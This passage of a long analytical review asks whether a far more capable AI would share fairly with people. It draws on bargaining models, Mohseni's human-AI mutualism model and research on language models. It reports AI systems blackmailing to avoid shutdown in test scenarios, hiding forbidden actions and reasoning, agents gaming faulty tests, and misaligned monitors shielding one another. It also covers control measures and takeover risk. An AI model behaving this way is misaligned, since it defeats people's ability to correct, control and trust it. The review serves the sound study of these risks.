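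In *If Evolution Favours Fairness, Why Does Inequality Persist?*, O'Connor reports similar results when one group has more income from elsewhere or a better alternative to bargaining. The stronger group does not always win, because chance can establish the opposite norm first. But in O'Connor's later model, a group that got more in one period had a higher disagreement point (what it receives if bargaining fails) in the next, and one group always ended up with a lasting advantage. LaCroix and O'Connor found that even one powerful member makes a norm favouring the whole group more likely, because people who learn to yield to that member also yield to others in the group.

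Small groups can lose out for a different reason. If 100 yellows and 900 greens meet at random, about 90% of a yellow's meetings are with greens, but only 10% of a green's are with yellows. Yellows therefore learn how to deal with greens faster than greens learn how to deal with yellows. Suppose the possible demands are 4, 5 and 6, and greens at first choose among them at random. A yellow who demands 4 always gets it, while one who demands 5 gets 3.3 on average and one who demands 6 gets 2. Yellows soon settle on 4, and greens then learn to demand 6. Justin Bruner, who described this effect, also found that it can favour the small group if high demands bring in more at first.

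People could escape an unfair norm by changing groups. In models by Popa and colleagues that O'Connor reviews, inequality cannot last if yellows can become greens, so the privileged have a reason to insist on differences that are hard to hide or change. Yellows who cannot switch could still refuse low shares together. One yellow's refusal achieves nothing, but many refusals would teach greens to demand less, much as a band teaches a bully to back down.

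### Whether the strong owe the weak justice

In 416 BC Athens sent a fleet to the small neutral island of Melos and demanded that it submit and pay tribute. In Thucydides' account, the Athenians say that justice is an issue only between equals in power, while the strong do what they can and the weak suffer what they must. The Melians warn that attacking a neutral will make enemies of other neutrals, and that Athens may itself need fair treatment one day. In terms of Nash's rule, the Melians were trying to convince Athens that its disagreement point was lower than it thought. The Athenians besieged the island, killed the men and enslaved the women and children. The historian Xenophon writes that the Athenians feared the same fate when they lost the war in 404 BC, but Sparta spared them.

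In 1751, David Hume imagined rational creatures so weak that they could never "make us feel the effects of their resentment". He thought that humanity would oblige us to treat them gently but that we would owe them no justice, because rules of justice exist only because they are useful to society, and rules protecting these creatures would not be. He added that Europeans had been tempted to see Native Americans this way and had abandoned humanity as well as justice in dealing with them, which suggests that the powerless should not count on gentle treatment.

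In *Morals by Agreement* (1986), David Gauthier tried to derive morality from what self-interested people would rationally agree to. He held that people may not improve their bargaining position by making others worse off. He could therefore accept a division of 7 and 3 if the party getting 7 would have kept 4 by its own efforts, but not if it got 7 by threatening to cost the other party 4. He argued that people have no reason to keep an agreement made under coercion once the coercion stops. This is a good argument against relying on threats that may one day fail, but it gives much less reason for restraint to a party whose power will never fade. Gauthier also accepted that animals and people with severe disabilities from birth fall outside a morality based on mutual benefit.

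Many philosophers consider that a decisive objection. John Rawls denied that giving to each according to their power to threaten is a conception of justice. In his theory, people choose principles without knowing how strong or talented they will be, so nobody can use those advantages to bargain. Brian Barry objected that justice based on mutual advantage fails the weak when they need it most. In 1990 Allen Buchanan argued that people can have rights even if they can neither contribute to others nor harm them.

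These critics have the better account of what justice requires. A baby has no bargaining power, but few people believe that this makes it less wrong to rob or hurt one. However, the Athenians could have lost the argument and still taken the island. Whether a division is just does not determine how long it lasts. Defenders of the convergence view therefore have to show both that the strong owe something to the weak and that the strong will act on that obligation.

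People can evidently understand the argument for fair division without applying it to everyone. O'Connor discusses the philosopher Charles Mills, who described a "racial contract" among white people that excluded everyone else. Countries that professed liberty and equality at home colonized and enslaved people abroad.

### How rulers and rebels shape morality

Buchanan, in *The Perpetual Struggle* (2022), tries to explain how power and moral ideas affect each other. He thinks that people have evolved a disposition to control others, a disposition to resist control, and some ability to judge which will succeed. Like Boehm, he thinks that shared moral ideas help foragers unite against a bully. In large societies, rulers need cooperation too, from soldiers, officials and nobles, so they develop their own moral arguments.

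Buchanan compares the result to an arms race. Rulers claim divine right, opponents reply with natural rights, and each side adapts to the other's ideas. He argues that foragers' methods failed in large societies partly because hierarchies became lasting institutions and most subjects were strangers who found it hard to trust one another. Like Powers and Lehmann, he thinks many rulers were also useful. Since doing without hierarchy might no longer be practical, the problem became how to prevent its abuse.

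People can lose control of the moral ideas they use. The English barons who forced Magna Carta on King John in 1215 wanted to protect themselves, but the principle that the king was not above the law later protected other people. The Soviet Union signed the Helsinki Accords in 1975 to secure recognition of its territorial gains, and dissidents then used the agreement's human rights language against the government.

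Buchanan argues that moral arguments must have some effect, because both sides keep using them and some arguments spread while others die out. He does not claim that they decide who wins. This seems right, but in his examples the powerful still needed something from others. European aristocrats granted liberties to towns because they needed the towns' money, and the free towns then gave serfs somewhere to escape to. A ruler who needed no money, soldiers or recognition would have had less reason to make the first concession.

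### Can fair norms outlast equal power?

The demand game suggests that a norm of equal division can survive some inequality in power. Suppose that everyone demands 5 out of 10, and one group then becomes able to keep 4 whenever bargaining fails. Nash's rule now gives that group 7. But as long as the others keep demanding 5, a member of the stronger group who demands 7 gets only 4, because the two demands exceed 10, so demanding 5 is still better. The norm stops serving the stronger group's interests only when its members can keep more than 5 without an agreement.

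Well before that point, the norm becomes easier to break. A player who tried for 7 and failed used to lose 5, but members of the stronger group now lose only 1, so they can keep trying until the others give in.

People seem to respond less to their bargaining position than the theory predicts. Anbarci and Feltovich (2017) found this in an experiment where players earned their disagreement payoffs, the amounts they would get without an agreement. In about a quarter of cases, one player's disagreement payoff was more than half the total. A norm of equal division could explain the smaller response, but that norm may be only a habit, like giving in the dictator game.

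Buchanan thinks moral concepts can come to bind even the people who first used them against opponents, especially when institutions enforce them. His best example is the campaign against slavery. Writers such as John Locke had used natural rights to argue against absolute monarchs, with no thought of freeing slaves. British and American abolitionists later used the same idea to persuade free people to act on behalf of the enslaved. Many did so without fearing the slaves or needing anything from them.

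That is hard to explain as strategic fairness, and it is stronger evidence for the convergence view than any of the simulations. But most slaveholders did not free their slaves as a result of losing the argument. British abolitionists had to win over Parliament, and ending slavery in the United States took a civil war. The enslaved benefited because the powerful were divided, and some were willing and able to coerce the rest. If a single party had held all the power, its victims would have had to rely on its conscience.

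## Whether a far more capable AI would have reason to share fairly

In *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable Under Capability Asymmetry*, Mohseni (2026) uses Nash's bargaining rule to examine the common hope that people and AI will keep needing each other and so both keep gaining. He argues that an AI's need for people, or its fear of them, can protect people for a time. Once the AI neither needs nor fears them, people stay as well off as they were before AI only if it cares about them.

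### People and AI as two bargaining parties

In Mohseni's model, people and AI divide one unit of resources, such as land, energy and materials. Four quantities matter most.

| Quantity | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Capability | How much of its own goal the AI achieves with one unit of resources |
| Independence | The fraction of its productivity the AI would keep without people's work, from 0 to 1 |
| Share people need | The share of resources that would leave people as well off as before AI |
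| Alignment | The weight the AI gives to people's welfare rather than to its own goal, from 0 to 1 |

"Care" here describes only how an AI reliably acts. Mohseni makes no claim about whether it feels anything.

People's welfare is 1 − e^(−s × x), where x is their share of the resources and s is how productive resources are when people use them. Before AI, people had all the resources and s was 1, so their welfare was 1 − e^(−1), or about 0.63. If AI makes resources four times as productive, s is 4 and people reach the same welfare with a quarter of the resources, since 4 × ¼ = 1.

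This is a low standard of fairness, since an AI that kept three quarters of everything would meet it. Mohseni notes that some outcomes would be rated differently under a standard of fair division.

### What an AI that does not care would leave

An AI with an alignment of 0 gives people resources only to keep them working. If its independence is 60%, it produces 60% of its full output when it takes everything. If it instead leaves people a quarter of the resources, it uses the remaining 75% at full productivity and produces 75%, so sharing is worthwhile. At an independence of 90%, it produces 90% by taking everything, so leaving people a quarter would be a loss.

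The break-even point is 75% independence, assuming that sustaining the labour, institutions and infrastructure the AI relies on takes no more than a quarter of the resources. If it took 40%, the break-even point would fall to 60%.

Capability does not change this limit. At an independence of 60%, an AI with a capability of 10 compares an output of 7.5 with one of 6, and one with a capability of 1,000 compares 750 with 600. Even an enormously capable AI would gain by sharing with people if it still needed them enough.

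People could also keep their quarter if they could do enough damage. A fully independent AI would leave it to them if it would otherwise lose more than a quarter of its output when bargaining broke down. But if the damage people can do stays the same while the AI's output grows, that damage shrinks as a fraction of the output.

People and an AI may settle on a different agreement even when one that benefits both is possible. Bargaining power in this model includes advantages such as patience, speed and the ability to make binding commitments. An AI with nearly all of the bargaining power gives people only the larger of two amounts: what it takes to sustain the human work it needs, or what people would have if bargaining failed. Suppose sustaining that work takes 5% of the resources, and people would lose half their former welfare if bargaining failed. The agreement then leaves people about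 half as well off as they were before AI, even if the AI can produce nothing without them.

Unlike the dominant animal in Vehrencamp's model, the AI may be able to worsen people's alternative to an agreement, for instance by taking land or energy they used to have. People could then accept a peaceful agreement that leaves them worse off than if AI had never existed.

Mohseni solved the model for 16,384 combinations of settings. Exchange could have kept people above their old level of welfare in 62% of them, but the agreement did so in only 37%. The AI's bargaining power accounted for the difference. These figures depend on the ranges he chose for the settings and are not probabilities.

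### How much an independent AI would have to care

A fully independent AI gains nothing from people's work, so it will leave them a quarter of the resources only if it values their welfare enough to make up for the loss. With a capability of 10, the quarter costs it 2.5 units of its own goal and gives people 0.63 units of welfare. The alignment it needs is at least

(capability × share people need) / (capability × share people need + 0.63)

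which is 2.5 / 3.13, or 0.80. This minimum holds for any bargaining rule. If the AI also has nearly all the bargaining power, it stops giving as soon as the next bit of resources matters more to its own goal than to people's welfare, and the requirement is somewhat higher.

| Capability | What leaving people a quarter costs the AI | Minimum alignment | Alignment needed if the AI has nearly all the bargaining power |
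|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.25 | 0.28 | 0.40 |
| 10 | 2.5 | 0.80 | 0.87 |
| 100 | 25 | 0.98 | 0.99 |
| 1,000 | 250 | 0.997 | 0.999 |

Mohseni proves that the requirement never falls when the AI becomes more independent, when it gains bargaining power, or when people stand to lose more from a breakdown. Each proof changes one of these and holds everything else fixed.

A figure such as 0.98 has no meaning by itself because it depends on the units used to measure the AI's goal and people's welfare. The trend is more informative. Each tenfold rise in capability requires the AI to give its own goal roughly a tenth as much weight.

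### The premise of insatiable goals

That trend depends on what Mohseni calls the premise of insatiable goals, which is that as an AI becomes more capable, the value to it of an extra unit of resources grows without limit relative to the unit's value to people. He supports part of the premise with the familiar argument that almost any open-ended goal is easier to achieve with more resources. But not every goal is open-ended; an AI that only had to keep a city's trains on time would soon have all the electricity it could use.

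The alignment required depends heavily on whether the value of the AI's goal grows with its capability. Among the settings where the AI was very independent, had great bargaining power and could make a breakdown very harmful to people, the median alignment required was 0.98 if that value grew and 0.51 if it did not. The 75% limit on exchange is the same either way.

Mohseni also assumes that AI will become more independent as it becomes more capable, that its bargaining power and people's potential losses will grow, and that the harm people can do to it will shrink relative to its output. These assumptions are plausible, but he does not derive them. If new tasks for people kept appearing, for example, AI might never become fully independent.

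The model doesn't test the convergence view, because Mohseni sets alignment as a number, separately from capability. A defender of convergence could reply that a more intelligent AI will care more. Judging by the table, that reply works only if the AI's care grows enough to offset every increase in what it could do with people's resources.

### Could people do well without the AI's care?

The economics writer Noah Smith, whom Mohseni discusses, thinks most people could have well-paid work even if AI were better at everything, because the amount of AI is limited. His argument relies on the theory of comparative advantage. Suppose that in an hour an AI can do either $1,000 worth of research or bookkeeping that would take a person ten hours. If it needs the bookkeeping done, it gains by hiring a person at any wage below $100 an hour and spending its own time on research.

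But the land and energy that support the bookkeeper could also run more AI. If those resources would run the AI for two hours in place of the person's ten, it could do twice the bookkeeping by letting the bookkeeper starve. Smith acknowledges this exception. Exchange protects people only if their contribution is worth more than the resources they need. At an independence of 90%, people who need a quarter of the resources add only a tenth of the AI's output. Competition between AI systems for human workers could raise people's share to that tenth, but no further. After the tractor arrived, the number of horses in the United States soon fell sharply, even though horses could still pull ploughs.

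Another reason for optimism is that people may come to need very few of the available resources. If AI raised human productivity as fast as its own capability, the share people needed would keep shrinking. If the AI's capability were 100 and people could use resources 40 times as productively, they would need only 2.5%, and the minimum alignment would be 0.80, the same as in the earlier example with a capability of 10. Mohseni accepts this as an objection to the premise of insatiable goals, but he doubts that people's needs can shrink indefinitely, since they will always require some land, food and energy. Needing less also gives no motive to share to an AI that doesn't care about people at all, because even 2.5% is a loss to it.

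An independent AI might simply leave people alone. Humans have driven many species to extinction but ignore most others, and avoiding a rival is often easier than fighting it. Mohseni agrees that people would keep what they had if the AI could get everything it wanted without touching their resources. This is a reason for optimism only if the AI's goals are modest or other resources are easier to reach. Farmers can clear a rainforest without any hostility towards its animals, and an AI could likewise harm people just by outbidding them for land and power. If it did leave people alone, they would be safe because it had little to gain by dominating them, just as patas monkey females are near-equals because they gain little by dominating each other.

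An AI could also leave people enough to live on without giving them a say. In an extension of the model, people value the ability to correct the AI as well as what they consume. If control makes up a quarter of their welfare, they would use full control to correct the AI half the time, and each correction prevents the AI from achieving any of its goal, then an AI with nearly all the bargaining power needs an alignment of at least 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.25), or 0.67, before people are better off than they were, even if its goals are satiable. If people corrected it every time, it would need 0.80, so an AI must care more about people to accept more effective oversight.

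The economist Robin Hanson relies on law instead. He argues that if people and AI respect the same property rights, people could live on income from what they own, as retirees do. Peter Salib and Simon Goldstein propose giving AI systems rights to own property and make contracts, so that both sides benefit from continued trade. They make an exception for the most capable systems, which might need nothing from people.

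Retired people can rely on the law partly because the people who enforce it also own property and expect to grow old. An AI that enforced the law would not have these reasons to protect human property, so people would again depend on how much it cared about them. Building legal constraints into the AI would be a form of alignment. If AI remained a tool with no goals of its own, the people who controlled it would be the stronger party, and everyone else would depend on how much those people cared about them.

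### Language models as dictators and proposers

AI systems could be fair because their developers train them to be. Language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, often share generously in the games that economists use to study people.

Einwiller, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues (2025) had eight mostly small or older language models play the dictator game in *Benevolent Dictators?*. They ran ten neutral wordings of the task ten times each, for up to 100 answers per setting. They also varied the amount, the currency and the system prompt, a developer's standing instructions to the model. Most of the models typically split the money equally, whereas people give away about 28% on average. Models that departed from an equal split usually gave more than half, though a small model called Qwen was more often selfish.

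Some of this generosity depended on details of the prompt. Longer system prompts made several models give more, and Google's Gemini gave far more when the prompt called the currency "BTC" instead of "Bitcoin". That difference in wording should not matter to a giver who cares about the recipient.

A bigger problem is that a language model has no use for $10. In Mohseni's terms, the money adds almost nothing to the AI's own goal, so even very slight alignment would lead it to give half away. The models could also only give money, not take it, and people in List's experiment became much less generous once they could do both.

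In the ultimatum game, instructions can remove a model's apparent sense of fairness. According to *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?* (2026), several studies found that language models refuse low offers, as people do, unless researchers tell them to act as purely rational maximizers. *Divergent Minds, Convergent Baselines* (2026) compares 15 studies of language models and people. In one of them, from 2024, agents with better reasoning played closer to the self-interested solution than to the way people play, which is the opposite of what the convergence view would predict.

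### When the other player can no longer punish

The largest of these studies, *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026), has a better test of strategic fairness. It covers 51,906 trials of 38 games with 25 language models from seven developers. In the ultimatum game, Anthropic's models offered 40–50% of the money, close to the human average of 40%, while OpenAI's newest models in the study offered less.

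Ten of the games measured cooperation. In the best known, the prisoner's dilemma, two players each get 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other gets nothing. When they play ten rounds, a selfish player has a reason to cooperate early on, because the other can punish a defection in the next round, but has no such reason in the last round.

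| Language model | Cooperation in all rounds | Cooperation in round ten |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 (Anthropic) | 71.5% | 56.9% |
| Gemini 3 Pro (Google) | 56.2% | 0% |
| GPT-5 Nano (OpenAI) | 1.5% | Below 2.7% |

Gemini 3 Pro cooperated more than half the time up to round nine and then always defected, as a strategically fair player would. People usually cooperate only 10–20% of the time in the final round. Claude's behaviour looks more like intrinsic fairness, though Affonso cannot rule out that Claude simply wasn't inclined to reason backwards from the last round. The larger models, including Claude Opus and Gemini 3 Pro, also faced only programmed opponents and played each one just once per game.

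The 25 models had similar scores for coordination and strategic reasoning, but their rates of cooperation differed by up to a factor of 48. A model's developer was a better predictor of its cooperation than its size, reasoning ability or generation. Over successive generations, cooperation fell from 50.3% to 1.5% among OpenAI's small models and rose from 8.3% to 56.8% among Google's Flash models. If intelligence reliably led to fairness, both rates should have risen.

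Some evidence does support the convergence view. Anthropic's larger models cooperated about 70% of the time and its small ones about 40%, and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 cooperated far more than the small GPT-5 models. Larger models may be better at learning cooperative norms from human writing. But developers may also train their large and small models differently, so this evidence is weak.

Developers have a reason to train AI to be fair, because people expect it. *Do people expect different behavior from large language models* (2026) reports two experiments, with 2,658 participants, on how people judge a language model acting on someone's behalf. For every dictator-game split that favoured the dictator, participants considered the choice less appropriate when the language model made it than when a person did. Such expectations put pressure on developers as long as customers can go elsewhere.

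### Whether training carries over

Training cannot cover every situation an AI will meet, least of all one in which nobody can stop it. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) studied how well Anthropic's training carried over to new situations. They tested older Claude models in fictional dilemmas. In one, an AI about to be shut down learns that the engineer responsible is having an affair, and could use this to blackmail him. The scenario tests whether an AI will use its leverage over people.

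Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in an average of 22% of runs across three such tests. Training it on about 10,000 examples of an AI resisting very similar temptations lowered the rate only to 15%. When the AI in the examples also explained its ethical reasons, the rate fell to about 3%, and a larger set of these examples lowered it to about 1%.

Training on conversations in which Claude advises a user facing an ethical dilemma worked equally well with about a twenty-eighth as much text. Claude never faced the temptation itself in these conversations, so it must have applied something it learned from advising others to its own actions. In another experiment, documents about Anthropic's constitution, which states how Claude should behave, and stories about admirable AI systems together reduced blackmail from 65% to 19%, though few of the stories resembled the test.

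Training on near-copies of the test was less reliable, because it reduced the misbehaviour that the test measured but not what separate audits found. Claude Sonnet 4 also misbehaved much more when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude, as if its good conduct depended partly on being in the role of Claude. Kutasov and colleagues have no systematic evidence on how their methods will work in much more capable models, and they call aligning superintelligent AI an unsolved problem.

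Lindsey (2026), who leads research at Anthropic into what happens inside its models, is less encouraging. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, he writes that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. He also reports that Claude and other AI systems have directed cyber exploits at real people and tried to cover up forbidden actions. His account is compatible with that of Kutasov and colleagues, who found both kinds of result, so some training carries over but developers cannot yet count on it.

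In Mohseni's model, partial success might not be enough. An AI may learn to care about something measurable that only partly tracks people's welfare, such as the approval of the people who rate its answers. If its alignment is 0.98 but only a tenth of what it cares about is people's actual welfare, it bargains like an AI with an alignment of 0.83. In the earlier example, 0.83 would be enough at a capability of 10 if the AI didn't have too much bargaining power, but far too little at a capability of 100.

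People could also retrain or switch off every AI in these tests. Good behaviour under those conditions could be strategic. Reading an AI's written reasoning is one way to find out, but this is becoming harder. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing its reasoning down, so his team is trying to detect hidden motives from activity inside the model instead.

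## Whether people acting together could restrain a far more capable AI

To restrain a bully, the members of a foraging band have to see what he did, talk about it freely, agree that it was wrong, and be able to hurt him or leave him. A !Kung camp met all four conditions, since everyone watched the meat being shared and anyone could mock an arrogant hunter, move away or, in the worst case, kill him. If exchange no longer protects people from an AI and they cannot count on the AI to care about them, they would have to meet the same conditions against a much more capable opponent.

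In *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, Bales distinguishes three losses that people would be trying to prevent. In domination, AI systems have illegitimate power over people. In incapacitation, people can no longer get food and shelter or build a worthwhile life. In disenfranchisement, humanity loses its influence over where civilization goes. Bales argues that the most radical losses would require extremely powerful AI, and he calls the case for expecting such power speculative. Anthropologists' standard of egalitarianism is stricter than avoiding the worst of these losses, because a group fails it once one member could command the others, even if that member never does.

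Numbers may help people less against AI than they help foragers against a strong individual. Under the square rule, many weak fighters can beat a strong one. But anyone with enough computing power can copy an AI, and Bales notes that AI systems might eventually outnumber people. People would then need control over something the AI systems depend on.

### Seeing the offence

In a camp of 30 people, everyone knows which hunter hoarded the meat, but it may be hard to tell which AI caused a harm. In *How to Count AIs*, Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) imagine a man who lets an AI assistant speed up his home internet. The assistant makes seventeen copies of itself, which consult other companies' AI systems and some small, cheap agents. Three months later, investigators tell the man that his network has been using a defence contractor's network without permission. By then the small agents no longer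 exist, and none of the remaining systems accepts responsibility. A court could punish the owner, but it could not deter the AIs responsible without knowing how many there were and which ones.

Arbel and colleagues propose a new kind of company, owned by identifiable people and run by AI systems, that could hold property and be sued. Every legally valid action would carry the company's digital certificate. The AI systems in charge would have a reason to obey the law, because a fine would leave them less money and computing power for their goals. They would also have a reason to keep out AI systems with different goals. This might work well, but only while courts can still take the company's property.

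There may also be no single offence to notice. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) describes how people could lose their influence without any AI seizing power. A firm lets an AI choose its suppliers, a ministry lets one draft regulations, and each decision makes sense by itself. Over time, the work becomes too fast and complicated for people to check, although every system may still be doing what its owner asked.

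People do not always lose power when they hand work over to an AI. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, point out that people may keep the right to decide, the option of replacing the system, and institutions that can change the arrangement. These are more definite things to watch for than a general feeling of dependence. For example, a hospital that uses AI to plan its shifts can take the job back only if its staff still know how to do it.

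### Talking freely

Foragers can discuss a bully when he isn't there, but people who get their news, advice and translations from AI systems would have to discuss those systems partly through the systems themselves. The systems may also be better at arguing than the people are.

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, compared AI and human persuaders in four experiments with 6,923 people. In the first, people rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI or a human persuader, and rated it again. The table shows how far human persuaders moved opinion relative to a non-political chat, and how much further AI moved it.

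| Human persuaders | Shift they achieved (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |
| The coached debaters, against an AI limited to human speed and message length | 9.7 | 0.0 |

The debaters had chosen the issues, prepared for hours and could win up to £1,000. Coaching let them practise against the AI that had beaten them and see what it would have written in their place. In another experiment, AI was more than three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations for Save the Children.

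AI's advantage seems to come from supplying more information, not from working out what would sway each person. In the last row, debaters averaged 54 words a message and took about a minute and a half to write each one, while the AI sent 294 words almost at once. Argyle et al. (2025) found little evidence that tailoring a message to the reader, or letting the reader reply, persuades much better than one generic message. Limiting the AI's speed and message length would therefore remove much of its advantage, for as long as people can enforce the limits.

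People who want to restrain AI can also use AI to persuade others. Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, found that language models outperformed standard campaign advertisements, and any campaign can use one. But if AI decides contests of persuasion, as Hackenburg and colleagues warn, the side with the best system may beat the side with the better arguments. A movement to restrain the most capable AI would probably have to rely on the second most capable one to make its case.

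### Agreeing to hold out

Foragers mostly agree on what counts as bullying. Getting companies and countries to refuse AI together is harder, because each one gains by using it. They might all prefer that everyone hold back, but none wants to go first. Kulveit and colleagues expect firms that insist on close human oversight to lose business to firms that don't, and countries that keep people in charge of defence to fear falling behind their rivals.

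Mohseni proves a related result about leverage. Suppose an AI needs electricity and ten identical regions can supply it. Each region had a welfare of 0.63 before AI and will have 0.30 if it makes no deal. A region that asks for 0.50 loses the sale to one that asks for 0.49, and the bidding continues until the winner gets 0.30. However badly the AI needs electricity, no region has leverage, because the AI can buy from another. The responders who competed to accept an offer in the ultimatum game were in the same weak position.

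If the ten regions sold their electricity jointly, the AI could not play them off against one another. Mohseni concludes that leverage belongs to whoever controls a chokepoint, something the AI needs and cannot get elsewhere. A union works the same way, but it has to stop its members from working during a strike, and the ten governments would have to trust one another not to make a private deal. The members of a small band can watch each other far more easily than governments can.

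### Strikes, taxes and soldiers

People can also withhold their work and spending. Kulveit and colleagues argue that states and economies have served people's interests partly because they needed people. Workers have received about 60% of US income for more than a century, and consumer spending makes up about 70% of the US economy. A company that mistreats people can therefore face a strike or a boycott. If AI systems do the work, a strike won't halt production, and people without wages will have little spending to withdraw.

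Governments have depended on people in similar ways. They needed taxpayers, so they benefited from a productive population. They needed educated workers and willing soldiers, which gave them a reason to build schools and extend political rights. Even a dictator needs police who will obey, and police sometimes refuse to fire on a crowd that might include their relatives. Automated police and soldiers would remove the risk of refusal, and automated surveillance could help a government stop a protest before it began.

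Kulveit and colleagues compare a future in which governments don't need their people's work with rentier states, which live on income such as oil revenue instead of taxing their citizens. Such governments can buy the loyalty of the army and the elite, and they have less need of anyone else's consent. The comparison supports the argument but does not prove it, because oil states differ from other countries in many ways. Norway was a democracy before it found oil and has remained one, though it still taxes its citizens heavily. Every country so far has also needed at least some of its people's work.

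If the economy no longer depended on people, the state could still protect them, for instance by taxing AI companies and paying everyone an income. Kulveit and colleagues argue that people would then depend on the state for their income, while the state would no longer depend on them for revenue. They could still vote, but a government that broke its promises would have less to fear. Payments may well be necessary, and they would be safer if people had some source of power besides the vote.

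Kulveit and colleagues say that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping this process, and that making each AI system follow its designers' intentions would not be enough. Their argument does not depend on AI wanting to dominate. It is the parity view applied to institutions, which treat people well while they need them and may stop when they no longer do.

### Switching a model off

People can still withdraw an AI system at short notice. On June 12, 2026, the US Commerce Department told the company Anthropic that it needed a licence to give any foreign person access to its Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models, even inside the United States. Anthropic could not check every user's nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for all customers worldwide (Khawam 2026, *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*). Access returned on July 1.

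The order worked because only Anthropic could turn the models off. According to Tech Policy Press, companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI typically run their models on servers in the United States and sell access to them, so the models never leave the country. The company obeyed and the models did nothing to stop it, so the episode is good evidence of a government's power over a company but only weak evidence that people could switch off a far more capable AI that resisted.

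Withdrawal also becomes harder as people rely more on a system. Axios' *The hidden risk of Trump's Anthropic crackdown* (2026) quotes Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, describing the withdrawal as "something that can happen with overreliance on certain models". A !Kung family could leave a camp because it could find food elsewhere, but a country that ran its hospitals and power grid on one model might hesitate to switch it off even with good reason.

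No one can shut down every copy of an open-weight model from one place, because anyone who has downloaded its weights, the numbers it learned in training, can run it. Khawam notes that developers lose control once they publish the weights. Such models are already common. According to Lawfare, Chinese open-weight models grew from less than 2% of traffic on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many models, in late 2024 to about 61% of usage among its top models in 2026. A government might also lack the authority to restrict open-weight models. In *The Supreme Court’s Open-Weight AI Regulation Gauntlet*, Thorlin (2026) finds that a series of Supreme Court rulings has left the US government only a narrow path to regulating them.

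Computer chips might still be a chokepoint, because every copy of an AI needs them. Khawam thinks export controls can work if governments apply them in the right places. However, the Lawfare article says that three years of American chip restrictions failed to open a lasting lead over China and may have sped up the loss of that lead. But those restrictions were one country's attempt to hold back another, and countries that agreed on a danger would have less reason to help each other's companies evade the controls.

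### Promises from a party that is growing stronger

Mohseni's model shows why people should settle terms with AI early. In a simplified version, people now get 6 units of output a year and an AI gets 4. If people let the AI become much more capable, total output will rise to 100, and a split of 20 for people and 80 for the AI would leave both much better off. But the AI will have far more bargaining power by then, and people expect it to leave them only 3. They therefore do better to halt its development and keep their 6, although both sides would get more under the 20/80 split.

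A promise of 20 would solve the problem if people could rely on it, but the AI would have to keep the promise after people had lost the power to enforce it. Mohseni suggests that while people can still call a halt, they build devices that bind AI to future terms. A device negotiated later would reflect the AI's greater strength and would have to bind a party that might outthink its enforcers.

Moderate alignment does not necessarily help. In one of Mohseni's worked examples, people halt wastefully in 65% of the later situations he considers if the AI gives their welfare no weight. With an alignment of 0.8, they do so in 86%, because the better early agreement gives them more to lose by going on. Wasteful halts disappear only when alignment rises just above 0.995. The percentages depend on his settings, but the reasoning is sound. People who are doing well under an AI they can still stop have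 good reason to be cautious about one they can't stop.

In the model, people are a single party that can decide to halt. In practice, if one company halted, a competitor might continue, and the first company would have given up its gains without making anyone safer. To be credible, a threat to halt needs agreement among competitors, as does a refusal to sell electricity.

### How much punishment is enough

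Suppose people did obtain AI systems that share. Other versions that keep everything for themselves could still spread. Mohseni assumes that AI variants grow in proportion to the resources they keep. If an aligned variant leaves people a share x, and monitors catch a misaligned variant with probability q and take a fraction σ of its resources, the misaligned variant spreads whenever

σ × q < x

For example, aligned systems might leave people 25% of what they have, while misaligned systems leave them nothing. If monitors catch 40% of misaligned systems and take half of what each caught system has, the expected loss is 20%, so misaligned systems grow faster than aligned ones. If monitors catch 60%, the expected loss rises to 30% and misaligned systems die out. More generous aligned systems need stronger protection, because a rival gains more by not sharing. The penalty can also be a developer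 retiring a model or customers leaving it.

The outcome is more fragile if the monitors are AI systems from the same population, since misaligned monitors don't report anyone. Suppose monitors would catch 90% of misaligned systems if all monitors were aligned, and the systems caught again lose half their resources. The aligned systems win as long as fewer than about 44% of all systems are misaligned. Above that point, there are too few aligned monitors to stop the misaligned systems from taking over. Mohseni therefore recommends choosing monitors from outside the population they watch.

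In an extension of the model with several AI systems, one well-aligned AI cannot make up for the others. Each AI benefits when the others give to people, so the less caring ones leave the giving to the most caring. The AIs that give then grow more slowly than those that keep their resources, and people's share eventually falls to or below the level they need to be as well off as before.

The result depends entirely on the assumption that selfish variants grow faster. Developers choose which models to copy, much as farmers choose which animals to breed, and customers may prefer a model that treats them well. Mohseni reasonably counts such choices as sanctions, but this means the formula describes a danger people could avoid by choosing carefully. They would have to do so continually, just as Boehm thought foragers had to keep resisting domination.

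### AI systems as allies

If many AI systems of similar ability shared the world with people, some could help people watch for and restrain any that tried to dominate. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) gives an idea of how groups of current AI agents respond to a rule-breaker. In 17 experiments, Vaid gave a total of 20,111 agents programming problems with a faulty test. An agent could act honestly, by submitting correct code that failed the test or by reporting the fault, or it could break its instructions by writing code just to pass the test.

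Agents running one OpenAI model cheated 7% of the time when they worked alone. In teams, 94% cheated after seeing that the system had accepted a teammate's cheat. Some agents copied cheats even after they were caught. An AI reviewer approved only 1 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents who then saw a cheat, nearly always labeled as rejected, also cheated.

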